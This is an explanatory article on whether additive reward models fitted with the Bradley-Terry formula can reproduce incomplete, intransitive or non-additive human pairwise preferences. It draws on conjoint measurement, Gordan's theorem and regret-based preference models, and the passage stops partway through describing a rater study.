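# Whether additive reward models can fit incomplete and intransitive human pairwise preferences

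## What is an additive reward model, and what are incomplete and intransitive preferences?

An additive reward model scores each part of two options and predicts that a person will prefer the option with the larger total score. The parts may be successive moments of a robot's movement or separate qualities of a written answer. Engineers fit these models to human comparisons, then use the fitted scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize its reward.

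Real preferences may not be complete and transitive, as a sum requires. A person with incomplete preferences cannot rank some pairs of options but does not consider them equally good. A person with intransitive preferences may choose A over B and B over C, but not A over C.

### Sums over time and sums over attributes

One common form of the model gives a reward to each time step of a trajectory, which is the sequence of states a system passes through and the actions it takes. The rewards in a segment, a short piece of a trajectory, add up to the segment's return. For example, a walking robot might get a reward of 2 for each time step it moves forward, 0 for each it stands still and −3 for each it lies on the floor. If it walks for three time steps and then falls, the return is 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3. If it walks, stops, walks and stops again, the return is 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 4, so the model predicts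 that people prefer the second segment.

We can write the return more compactly as w·φ(x). Here φ(x), the feature vector of option x, lists how many steps the robot spends in each state, which is (3, 0, 1) for the segment with the fall and (2, 2, 0) for the halting walk. The vector w lists the scores, (2, 0, −3), and w·φ(x) is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. Since φ holds only counts, the return doesn't depend on the order of the states. A segment in which the robot starts on the floor, gets up and walks for three steps also has a return of 3.

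The other common form adds up the attributes of a single answer. In *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset of chatbot answers from the chip company NVIDIA, people rated each answer on overall helpfulness and on four narrower attributes. Correctness covers factual accuracy and whether the answer includes everything the instruction required. Coherence means the answer is consistent and easy to follow, complexity runs from simple to difficult language, and verbosity is low when the answer gets straight to the point. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), scores each attribute from 0 to 4. Its correctness ratings closely tracked helpfulness (a correlation of 0.94), while verbosity had almost no relation to it (0.06).

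Suppose a model gives correctness a weight of 1, coherence 0.5, complexity 0 and verbosity −0.25. Answer A is accurate but long, with attribute scores (4, 3, 2, 4), for a total of 4 + 1.5 + 0 − 1 = 4.5. Answer B is a little less accurate but brief, with scores (3, 4, 1, 1), for a total of 3 + 2 + 0 − 0.25 = 4.75. The model therefore predicts a narrow preference for B. The formula is again w·φ(x), but φ now contains attribute scores instead of the counts used in the robot example.

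The summed-reward version in deep learning goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They described preferences as "generated by" a reward function when the person prefers one segment to another whenever the first segment's rewards have the larger sum. Earlier systems had assumed that reward was a weighted sum of features that programmers chose by hand, but Christiano and colleagues let a neural network assign a reward to every combination of observation and action. The return is still additive over steps, with φ now counting each distinct combination and w holding the network's output for it. In their Atari games, the reward at each step depended on the last four observations, so the return could depend slightly on the order of observations.

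### Fitting the scores to comparisons

To fit a reward model, Christiano and colleagues showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and game-playing agents. The person chose the better clip, marked the two as equally good, or said that they could not compare them. The researchers stored the choices and ties in a database and left out the pairs that the person could not compare.

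The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns scores into probabilities. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A over B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

The log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's score minus B's. A difference of 0 gives A a 50% probability of being chosen, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction.

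Log loss measures how badly these probabilities match the recorded choices. The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, and the log loss is the average over all comparisons. Answer B's lead of 0.25 gives it a 56% chance of winning, so the loss on that comparison is 0.58 if the rater chooses B and 0.83 if the rater chooses A.

Gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. For a weighted sum, the change after one comparison is

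step size × (1 − p) × (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)),

where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Suppose the rater picks the long answer A, to which the model gave only 44%. The attribute scores of A minus those of B are (1, −1, 1, 3). With a step size of 0.1, the weight on verbosity moves from −0.25 to about −0.08, the other three weights move by about 0.06 each, and the predicted chance of choosing A rises to 60%. Training repeats such steps over many comparisons until the loss stops falling. As Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out, the linear version of this procedure is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors.

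Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people occasionally slip even when one clip is plainly better. The predicted probability therefore never goes above 95%. They also ran the fitting in a loop. The agent trained on the current reward estimate, its new behaviour supplied new clips, and new comparisons updated the estimate. With 700 human comparisons per task, this nearly matched training on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. This is good evidence that the procedure works, but weaker evidence that human preferences are additive, since each task already had a built-in reward that adds up over steps, and the researchers told the raters what the task was.

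Most reward models for language models keep the Bradley-Terry formula but don't calculate the reward as a sum. Sun and colleagues describe the usual design, in which a neural network takes a numerical representation of the prompt and answer together and outputs a single reward. This is a scalar reward model because each option gets one number, but it is not additive over the parts of the answer, so the contribution of a good opening paragraph can depend on what follows it. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these training methods, the Bradley-Terry formula still assumes that preferences are transitive and depend only on differences in reward.

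### Orders, gaps and circles

The definitions here follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) and use the standard relation "at least as good as". A person strictly prefers A to B if she regards A as at least as good as B but not B as at least as good as A. She is indifferent if she regards each as at least as good as the other. If she regards neither as at least as good as the other, the two are incomparable for her. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

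Preferences are complete when every pair of options is comparable. A diner with complete preferences could say, for any two dishes on the menu, which one she prefers or that she likes them equally. People often don't need complete preferences. Someone who knows she wants A out of five objects doesn't have to rank the other four. Some gaps exist only because the person hasn't thought about the pair, and they close when she does. Others could close in more than one way, and some may never close because she has no common basis for weighing one option's advantages against the other's.

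Incomparability is easy to confuse with indifference, since in both cases the person prefers neither option. The essay *Why Not Subagents?* illustrates the difference with someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni. If she were indifferent in both cases, mushroom would be as good as anchovy and anchovy as good as pepperoni, so mushroom would be as good as pepperoni. But she prefers pepperoni, so at least one of the other two pairs must be incomparable for her.

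Preferences are transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. For example, someone with transitive preferences who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as cocoa, also likes tea at least as much as cocoa. A partial preorder is transitive but can leave some pairs unranked. For example, a flat-hunter might regard one flat as at least as good as another only if its rent is no higher and its commute is no longer. She ranks a cheap, close flat above an expensive, distant one, but doesn't rank a cheap, distant flat against an expensive, close one.

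Transitivity can fail simply because some differences are too small to notice. The encyclopedia describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, starting with an unsweetened one, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may call each pair of neighbours equally good and still clearly prefer the unsweetened cup to the one with 999 grains. An additive model fits this case well if it predicts probabilities. If each grain lowers the score by 0.01, the model predicts an almost even split between neighbours (50.2% to 49.8%) and a near-certain preference for the unsweetened cup over the sweetest.

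A cycle of strict preferences is harder. In the philosopher George Schumm's example, a person compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Boxes 1 and 2 seem equally nice to her except that box 1 has the nicer red ball. In the same way, box 2 beats box 3 only on green, and box 3 beats box 1 only on blue. She therefore prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. Her judgements of each colour have the same flaw as the coffee drinker's. For example, she finds the red balls in boxes 2 and 3 equally attractive, and those in boxes 3 and 1 equally attractive, but still notices that the one in box 1 is nicer than the one in box 2.

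A reward model learns from the choices raters make, rational or not, so whether a rational person could have such preferences is a separate dispute. The usual argument against them is the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better, can trade all the way round and end up with her original stamp, thirty cents poorer. The argument works only if she keeps paying for the next swap no matter how much she has already lost.

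### Missing, noisy and pooled judgements

A dataset of comparisons can look incomplete or intransitive even when every individual's preferences are complete and transitive. The simplest case is an unasked pair, for which nobody collected a judgement. Sun and colleagues note that reward-model datasets often hold only about half as many comparisons as answers, with each answer typically appearing in a single comparison. For 1,000 answers, that means roughly 500 comparisons out of 499,500 possible pairs. Public chatbot rankings are far denser. In one that they cite, people had made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. When a pair is missing from a sparse dataset, we can't tell whether a rater could have judged it. And if each answer appears only once, no three answers are all compared with one another, so we can't use the data to detect a cycle or rule one out.

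Forcing raters to choose creates the opposite problem, because it hides incomplete preferences. *Extracting preference relations from data* explains that a forced-choice experiment that presents every pair once, and loses no responses, yields complete preferences by construction. A rater who finds two options incomparable still has to click on one, and the click is recorded as an ordinary preference. Only an interface with a separate response for "cannot compare", such as the one Christiano and colleagues used, can record that the rater found the options incomparable.

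Choices are also noisy. The same person may answer the same question differently the second time, and a few careless clicks can produce a cycle. Researchers therefore often define preference by frequency, so that a person weakly prefers A to B if she chooses A at least half the time. Transitivity then has several probabilistic versions. Suppose P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 0.5.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least 0.5.
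- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities.

A rater who chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 60% of the time satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but violates strong stochastic transitivity. The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies both. Because its score differences add up, the two 70% preferences imply an 84% probability of choosing A over C. A rater who chooses A over C 75% of the time would therefore satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but still not fit the model.

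Noise alone does not easily explain violations of weak stochastic transitivity. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, note that if a person chooses by a fixed utility plus symmetric random error, her long-run choice frequencies can never violate it. Asymmetric errors, however, can produce violations. Testing for violations also requires many repeated choices by the same person, which reward-model datasets seldom contain.

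Even then, a breach does not prove that preferences are intransitive. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a doctoral student who repeatedly offers his adviser two of three meeting places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She chooses A over B in 20 of 30 cases, B over C in 20 of 30, and C over A in 20 of 30, so her choices seem to form a cycle. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking is A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on another, and C, A, B on the last. Every choice she makes follows a transitive ranking, but the ranking changes with the day.

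The same arithmetic applies to a group if three raters take the place of the three days. Pooled preferences are the shares of raters who prefer one option to another. They can form a cycle with a two-thirds majority at every step, even when each rater ranks the options consistently. This matters for reward models because developers usually combine judgements from many people and fit them as if they came from one person. A cycle in the pooled data may reflect one person's intransitive preferences, one person's shifting priorities, or disagreement between people, and the pooled percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

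### Three ways a sum can fail

Preferences can be complete and transitive without being additive. For example, a diner might rank four meals, from best to worst, as steak with red wine, fish with white wine, steak with white wine, and fish with red wine. A scalar model can reproduce this ranking by giving the meals scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, but a model that adds a score for the dish to a score for the wine cannot, because the fish meals require white wine to score higher than red and the steak meals require the reverse.

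Preferences are incomplete when a person neither prefers one of two options nor considers them equally good. For example, someone looking for a flat may never contradict herself but still leave a cheap, distant flat and an expensive, close one unranked. A reward model gives each flat a number, and any two numbers either rank the flats or make them equal.

Finally, preferences may contain cycles, like those over the boxes of ornaments. Box 1 would need a higher score than box 2, box 2 a higher score than box 3, and box 3 a higher score than box 1. No three numbers can meet all these conditions, whether or not they are sums.

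## When can a sum of scores reproduce every comparison?

A weighted sum can reproduce a set of strict comparisons unless some of them cancel out. To see whether they do, we take the difference vector of each comparison,

d = φ(winner) − φ(loser),

which lists how much more of each feature the chosen option has than the rejected one. Scores w reproduce the comparison if w·φ(winner) is larger than w·φ(loser), which is the same as w·d > 0. A perfect fit therefore needs one w that makes w·d positive for every comparison at once.

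### The difference-vector test

The mathematician Paul Gordan worked out in 1873 when such a w exists. In the version that Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, gives, exactly one of these statements is true of any finite list of difference vectors:

- Some w makes w·d positive for every d on the list.
- Some non-negative multipliers p₁, …, pₙ, not all zero, make p₁d₁ + … + pₙdₙ equal to zero.

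No w can make w·d positive for every d if the d vectors cancel. If every w·d were positive, then p₁(w·d₁) + … + pₙ(w·dₙ) would be positive too, since no term is negative and at least one is above zero. But if the vectors cancel, so that p₁d₁ + … + pₙdₙ = 0, the same sum equals w·0, which is 0. The harder part of the theorem is proving that a suitable w exists whenever the d vectors don't cancel.

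Suppose a rater compares answers that have two features, correctness and brevity. She gives up one point of brevity for one point of correctness, so d₁ = (1, −1). She also gives up one point of correctness for two points of brevity, so d₂ = (−1, 2). Scores of 3 per point of correctness and 2 per point of brevity reproduce both choices. Then, between two equally correct answers, she picks the one with one point less brevity, so d₃ = (0, −1). Any two of these choices can be reproduced by some pair of scores, but no scores reproduce all three, because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = (0, 0). The first two choices together imply that brevity has a positive score, and the third implies that it has a negative one.

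We can also draw each difference vector as an arrow from the origin. A vector w fits if it makes an angle of less than 90° with every arrow, so all the arrows must lie strictly on one side of a line through the origin (or a plane, if there are three features). The arrows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) meet this condition. If we add (0, −1), the three arrows surround the origin, so no line through it has all of them strictly on one side.

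Even a single comparison can be impossible to reproduce if its difference vector is zero, because both options then get the same total score. For example, the robot's walk that ends in a fall has the same feature vector as its recovery from the floor, so if a rater prefers the recovery, no scores for walking, standing and lying down can reproduce her choice.

Ties need a small change, which Theodore Motzkin made in his 1934 doctoral thesis. A tie requires w·d = 0, so its multiplier can have either sign, but at least one strict comparison must still have a positive multiplier. Pairs the rater declined to rank add no condition.

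A computer can run this test as a linear program, which finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities and minimize a total. If any w fits, we can scale it up until w·d is at least 1 for every comparison. We therefore give each comparison a shortfall s ≥ 0, require w·d + s ≥ 1, and minimize the sum of the shortfalls. If the minimum is zero, the scores fit. Otherwise, the solution of the dual problem, which most solvers also report, gives the multipliers of a cancelling combination and shows which comparisons conflict. In the example with three choices, the minimum is 3 and the multipliers are 1, 1 and 1.

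Decision analysts have long used this method to work out how much weight a person gives to each attribute of a choice. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, a survey of such methods by Bouyssou and Pirlot, describes UTA, a technique in which the person ranks a few familiar options and a linear program searches for scores that reproduce the ranking. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that when no scores fit, the program's answer depends heavily on how it adds up the shortfalls. The resulting scores may also contradict more of the person's judgements than necessary, because finding the smallest number of contradictions requires an integer program, which is usually much harder to solve.

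### A complete and transitive ranking that no sum fits

The diner who matches wine to food shows how orderly preferences can fail the test. Let A1 be steak, A2 fish, B1 red wine and B2 white wine. She prefers A1B1 to A2B1 but A2B2 to A1B2. With one feature for each dish and each wine, the meals have these feature vectors:

| Meal | Steak | Fish | Red | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1B1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
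| A2B1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A2B2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A1B2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first choice gives d₁ = (1, −1, 0, 0) and the second gives d₂ = (−1, 1, 0, 0). The wine cancels out because both meals in each comparison have the same wine. The two vectors add up to zero, so no additive scores fit both choices.

We can still reproduce her full ranking, A1B1, A2B2, A1B2, A2B1, by giving each meal its own score. In the test, each meal then has its own feature, and the difference vectors no longer cancel. When every option has its own feature, the difference vectors of strict comparisons cancel only if the comparisons contain a cycle. The vectors of a cycle cancel whatever features we choose. So preferences that fail the test with features for dishes and wines but pass with a feature for each meal contain no cycle, but they are not additive.

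The Bradley-Terry model still returns scores for the diner's two choices. If the data contain both choices equally often, it gives steak and fish the same score and predicts that she will choose each half the time. If three quarters of the comparisons were with red wine, it predicts that she will choose steak over fish 75% of the time with either wine, even though she prefers fish with white. The size and direction of the error depend on how often the researchers asked about each pair.

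This can also happen with sequences. In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, a person prefers pizza to steak but also likes variety. She prefers pizza today and steak tomorrow to pizza on both days, and steak today and pizza tomorrow to steak on both days. The first choice replaces tomorrow's pizza with steak and the second replaces tomorrow's steak with pizza, so the difference vectors cancel.

### Adding a feature for the combination

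We can repair the fit by adding a feature that equals 1 when the wine suits the dish and 0 otherwise. The difference vectors become (1, −1, 0, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0, 0, 1), and their sum is (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) instead of zero. If steak scores 2, red wine 1, a good match 3, and fish and white wine 0, the four meals score 6, 3, 2 and 1, which matches the diner's ranking.

Sometimes an additive model needs only finer features, not features for combinations. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe someone who prefers three pairs of trousers and no jacket to three jackets and no trousers, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. If the features are the numbers of trousers and jackets, the difference vectors are (3, −3) and (−3, 3). These sum to zero, so no weights on the features can fit both choices. A model with a separate score for each quantity can fit both, for example by giving three pairs of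 trousers a score of 3, six pairs a score of 4 and three jackets a score of 2. A robot's reward model that counts time steps has the same weakness as the model that counts clothes, since the tenth second of walking must be worth as much as the first.

Adding features weakens generalization. A plain additive model of meals can learn that a diner prefers lamb to fish from comparisons with red wine, and predict the same preference with white wine. A model with one free number per meal can't predict preferences about a meal that nobody compared. A model with the match feature generalizes better than the second but not as well as the first, and someone has to decide in advance whether lamb suits white wine.

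The number of scores also grows quickly when each combination gets its own score. With five attributes rated from 0 to 4, as in HelpSteer2 (counting overall helpfulness), a linear model has 5 weights, a model with a score for each level of each attribute has 25 scores, and a model with a score for every combination has 3,125. For segments of four time steps in a world with ten states, scoring each state takes 10 scores, while scoring each sequence takes 10,000.

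According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, many decision analysts think such failures almost always come from a poor choice of attributes, so a model of the person who likes variety simply needs an attribute for variety. Revising the attributes is often good practical advice, but the resulting fit can't show that people judge by adding scores, because with enough attributes a sum can fit any set of strict comparisons that contains no cycle. A good fit is evidence of additivity only if the researchers chose the attributes before they saw the comparisons, and chose few enough that the model could have failed.

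### Cancellation conditions

Conjoint measurement, a theory economists and psychologists developed in the early 1960s, states the same requirement as a list of conditions on preferences. The first, independence, means that a value two options share doesn't affect which of them a person prefers. The diner violates it because her choice between steak and fish depends on the wine.

The general version is a cancellation condition for each whole number m from 2 upwards. Suppose two lists of m options contain each attribute value the same number of times. If each of the first m − 1 options on list one is at least as good as its counterpart on list two, then the last option on list one must not be strictly better than its counterpart. For the diner, list one is A1B1 and A2B2, and list two is A2B1 and A1B2. Both lists contain one steak, one fish, one red and one white, but she prefers the list-one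 meal in both pairs, so she violates the condition for m = 2.

This is Gordan's theorem in another form. When two lists contain the same values, their difference vectors add up to zero. Border also gives a version of the theorem with whole-number multipliers, which applies if the features are whole numbers or fractions. A multiplier of 3 then means that a comparison appears three times in the lists.

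Bouyssou and Pirlot report that additive scores exist for a finite set of options if and only if preferences are complete and satisfy the condition for every m. Without requiring completeness, *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) uses a related condition to obtain a set of utility functions instead of one.

Independence alone is not enough, even when more of every attribute is always better. Suppose a rater judges answers by accuracy and clarity, each of which can be high (H), medium (M) or low (L). If we write accuracy first, her ranking from best to worst is

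HH, MH, HM, HL, MM, LH, LM, ML, LL.

This is an example of Bouyssou and Pirlot's with their letters replaced. At any level of clarity she prefers more accuracy, and at any level of accuracy she prefers more clarity. But three of her preferences conflict:

- She prefers HL to LH, so going from low to high must add more to the score for accuracy than for clarity.
- She prefers LM to ML, so going from low to medium must add more for clarity.
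- She prefers MH to HM, so going from medium to high must also add more for clarity.

The score for clarity would have to rise more on each half of the scale but less over the whole, which is impossible for a sum. A looser model can fit her preferences, though. *Nontransitive Decomposable Conjoint Measurement* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2002) discusses a model that gives each attribute a score and combines the scores with any function that increases in each of them. On a finite set, this model can fit any preferences that are complete and transitive, as long as each single attribute is independent of the rest. Even this model can't fit the diner's preferences, because steak would need a score both higher and lower than that of fish.

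No finite list of cancellation conditions is enough to guarantee that a sum of scores can reproduce the preferences on all finite sets, because for every m there are preferences that satisfy the condition for m but violate the one for m + 1. The same difficulty arises for judgements that one event is more likely than another. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) explains that a simple additivity condition proposed by the statistician Bruno de Finetti doesn't guarantee that probabilities can match such judgements, and that the standard remedy is an infinite list of cancellation axioms. For any particular dataset, however, a linear program checks all the relevant conditions at once.

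### From memoryless preferences to a sum of rewards

In a trajectory, unlike a meal, each step leads to the state from which the next one starts. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses this structure to find which preferences a sum of rewards can represent. It considers preferences over lotteries, which are gambles such as a 50% chance of one trajectory and a 50% chance of another.

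The derivation starts from the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. A person's preferences over lotteries over trajectories must be complete and transitive. They must also be continuous, so that if the person ranks M between L and N, some gamble between L and N is as good as M. Finally, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not change which one the person prefers. If all four axioms hold, each trajectory has a utility, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. These axioms alone don't require a trajectory's utility to be the sum of scores for its steps.

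Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh then added memorylessness. If two lotteries start from the same state, putting the same past in front of both must not change which is better. They proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if each step t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that

u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t) × u(τ),

where τ is the rest of the trajectory and an empty trajectory has a utility of 0. The multiplier appears because a person's preferences over lotteries determine her utilities only up to a shift and a positive change of scale. A step in front of τ can therefore shift and rescale the utilities of what follows, but can't reorder them.

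Preferences can be memoryless and still not fit a sum. Suppose a robot takes one of two routes to a junction and then one of two exits. Route 1 has a reward of 2 and multiplies the exit's reward by 4, while route 2 has a reward of 1 and multiplies the exit's reward by 1. Exit 1 has a reward of −1 and exit 2 has a reward of −2. On its own, route 1 is better than route 2, and exit 1 is better than exit 2. But route 1 with exit 1 has a utility of 2 + 4 × (−1) = −2, which is worse than the utility of route 2 with exit 2, 1 − 2 = −1. A plain sum would give 1 and −1, which reverses the ranking.

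To rule this out, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replaced memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. Suppose two gambles each have a branch that occurs with the same probability and starts with the same trajectory. Under this axiom, replacing that trajectory in both gambles with another that ends in the same state must not change which gamble a person prefers.

The proof that the multiplier must now be 1 is short. A coin toss between τ and nothing is as good as a coin toss between nothing and τ. By additivity, we can put step t in front of the first outcome on each side and the gambles stay equally good:

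½(r(t) + m(t)u(τ)) + ½ × 0 = ½r(t) + ½u(τ).

This reduces to m(t)u(τ) = u(τ), so m(t) = 1 whenever u(τ) is not zero, which leaves the ordinary sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh concede that the additivity axiom is hard to interpret. It implies that when some parts of a trajectory are fixed, we can choose the best version of each remaining part separately, which is easier to check for a given task.

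The diner's preferences violate memorylessness if A1 and A2 are first steps that lead to the same state and B1 and B2 are second steps, because she prefers B1 after A1 but B2 after A2. The more general model doesn't help, because a positive multiplier can't reverse the order of B1 and B2. But if the state records the first step, B1 after A1 and B1 after A2 become different steps, and each can have its own reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the state in such cases, which is equivalent to adding a feature for the combination.

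In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) let each reward depend on the whole history so far. The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are then enough to guarantee that a sum of rewards can represent the preferences. Requiring a sum adds no further restriction, because the last reward can be chosen separately for each full trajectory.

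A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express every task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that decide whether such a reward exists for a given task and construct one if it does. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that the tasks include partial orderings of fixed-length trajectories, which closely resemble comparisons of clips. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more broadly that a reward function can encode only goals with no incomparable outcomes.

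These axioms state conditions that a person's preferences would have to meet, and raters seldom face lotteries. They usually compare two definite clips, and for these comparisons a sum of scores only has to pass the difference-vector test. Experiments are needed to determine whether people actually add up the parts of a clip.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

If one set of scores fits, many others do too. If v·d = 0 for every recorded comparison, then w + v gives the same predictions as w on all of them, so further training on the same pairs cannot distinguish the two.

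The most familiar case is a constant added to the reward at every time step. When all segments have the same length, the constant shifts both returns equally. In the robot example, the halting walk beat the walk with a fall by 4 to 3. If we add 3 to each reward, it wins by 16 to 15. The constant can still change what an agent learns if the agent controls how long a task lasts. It tries to finish quickly when the reward is −1 per step, but tries never to finish when the reward is +1. Comparisons between segments of different lengths can determine the constant if the model sums the rewards instead of averaging them.

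Even apart from the constant, the order of segments may not determine the size of rewards precisely enough to identify the best behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives examples in which two reward functions produce the same preferences over segments of one or two steps but need not lead to the same best behaviour. Suppose a rater compares single steps and prefers walking to standing and standing to lying on the floor. Rewards of 2, 0 and −3 fit her choices, and so do 4, 0 and −3. If the robot has to choose between standing still and a move that leads to walking or lying on the floor with equal probability, standing still is better under the first set of rewards (0 against an average of −0.5), but the move is better under the second (0.5 against 0). As the paper points out, this is why utility theory requires preferences over lotteries.

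The comparisons may also leave the order of an uncompared pair undetermined. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe someone who compares five rods by length, some of them laid end to end. Lengths of 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 reproduce every comparison, and so do 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29. But the person never compared the combined length of rods 2 and 3 with that of rods 1 and 4. The first set makes them equal (35 each), while the second makes rods 2 and 3 longer (33 to 32).

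Other unasked pairs have a forced answer. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) calls one option necessarily preferred to another when every additive model that fits the person's recorded answers ranks it higher. For the weighted sums used here, this happens when the unasked pair's difference vector is a combination of recorded difference vectors with non-negative multipliers. For example, the choices (1, −1) and (−1, 2) add up to (0, 1), so any scores that fit both choices must be higher for the briefer of two equally correct answers.

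If each option has its own free score, we can use a graph to find which comparisons the data leave undetermined. The graph has a point for every option and a line for every recorded comparison. If no lines connect two groups of options, we can add any constant to all the scores in one group without changing the predictions for recorded comparisons. The data therefore don't determine how an option in one group compares with an option in the other. When each answer appears in only one comparison, as in many of the reward-model datasets that Sun and colleagues describe, every pair is a separate group. Shared features can let a model make predictions across groups, since a weight on correctness learned from cooking questions also applies to answers about programming. But these predictions assume that the same weights hold everywhere, and they don't show that a rater could rank the answers.

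Finally, the data may not determine how large the scores should be. If w fits every strict comparison, so does any larger multiple of w, and the larger scores give a lower log loss. A score difference of 1 in favour of the chosen option gives a loss of 0.31, a difference of 2 gives 0.13, and a difference of 5 gives 0.007. With such perfectly separable data, the loss has no minimum, and the scores keep growing for as long as training continues. The 10% chance of a random answer in Christiano and colleagues' model keeps the loss above 0.05 but doesn't stop the growth. Engineers can stop it by penalizing large scores or ending training early, but then the scale of the scores and the model's confidence depend on the penalty or stopping point they choose.

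A finite best fit requires conflicting comparisons. At the minimum of the log loss, the sum of (1 − p) × d over all comparisons is zero, where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded choice and d is the difference vector for that comparison. Since 1 − p is always positive, this is a cancelling combination that includes every comparison. Erich Stiemke's 1915 theorem, which Border also covers, implies the converse, that if such a combination exists, no change of scores can keep reducing the loss forever. For example, if a rater chooses A over B in 7 of 10 trials, the difference vectors point in both directions, and the best score difference is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If she chooses A all ten times, the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, so no finite difference is best.

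## Do people judge a sequence by adding up its parts?

Reward models that learn from clips still usually score a clip by combining the rewards of its steps, as in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Experiments with human raters suggest that people also care about where a clip leads. Psychologists have found that people looking back on an experience weigh some moments much more heavily than others. Such preferences can be complete and transitive and still not match a plain sum.

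### Partial return and regret

Researchers call the return of a segment its partial return, because the segment is only part of a longer trajectory. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the additive model predicts an even split, but most people would probably prefer the first clip.

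W. Bradley Knox and colleagues give an example like this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* and propose that raters compare regret instead. Regret measures how far the behaviour in a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If every action has a certain outcome,

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)),

where V(s) is the largest return the robot could still collect from state s. If the robot starts five steps from the goal, V(start) is −5. Two steps towards the goal leave it with V(end) = −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away leave it with V(end) = −7 and a regret of 4. The regret model uses minus the regret as the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, so it gives the first clip a 98% chance of winning.

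Partial return and regret can also rank two clips in opposite orders. In another example from the paper, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the scrape carries a penalty, but the second has the lower regret.

When outcomes are uncertain, regret compares the average result of each action with that of the best action, so luck doesn't affect it. The robot, for example, had to choose between standing still and a move that led to either walking or lying on the floor. When walking is worth 2, the move has a regret of 0.5, even in a clip where the robot ends up walking. When walking is worth 4, standing still has a regret of 0.5 instead. A rater who goes by regret prefers standing still in the first case and the move in the second,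 so her choices distinguish the two cases, which choices based on partial return would not.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are always enough to identify optimal behaviour. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The top-ranked segments therefore contain only optimal actions, and together they show which actions are optimal in every state. Comparisons based on partial return don't guarantee this. The theorem is a reason to want raters who compare segments by regret, but it isn't evidence that people do, and such raters would have to recognize optimal behaviour.

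### The delivery study

To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The raters first learned to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A coin added $1, and a roadblock subtracted $1.

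Each rater then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short routes by picking one, marking them as the same or answering "can't tell". The researchers excluded the "can't tell" answers, as well as raters who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

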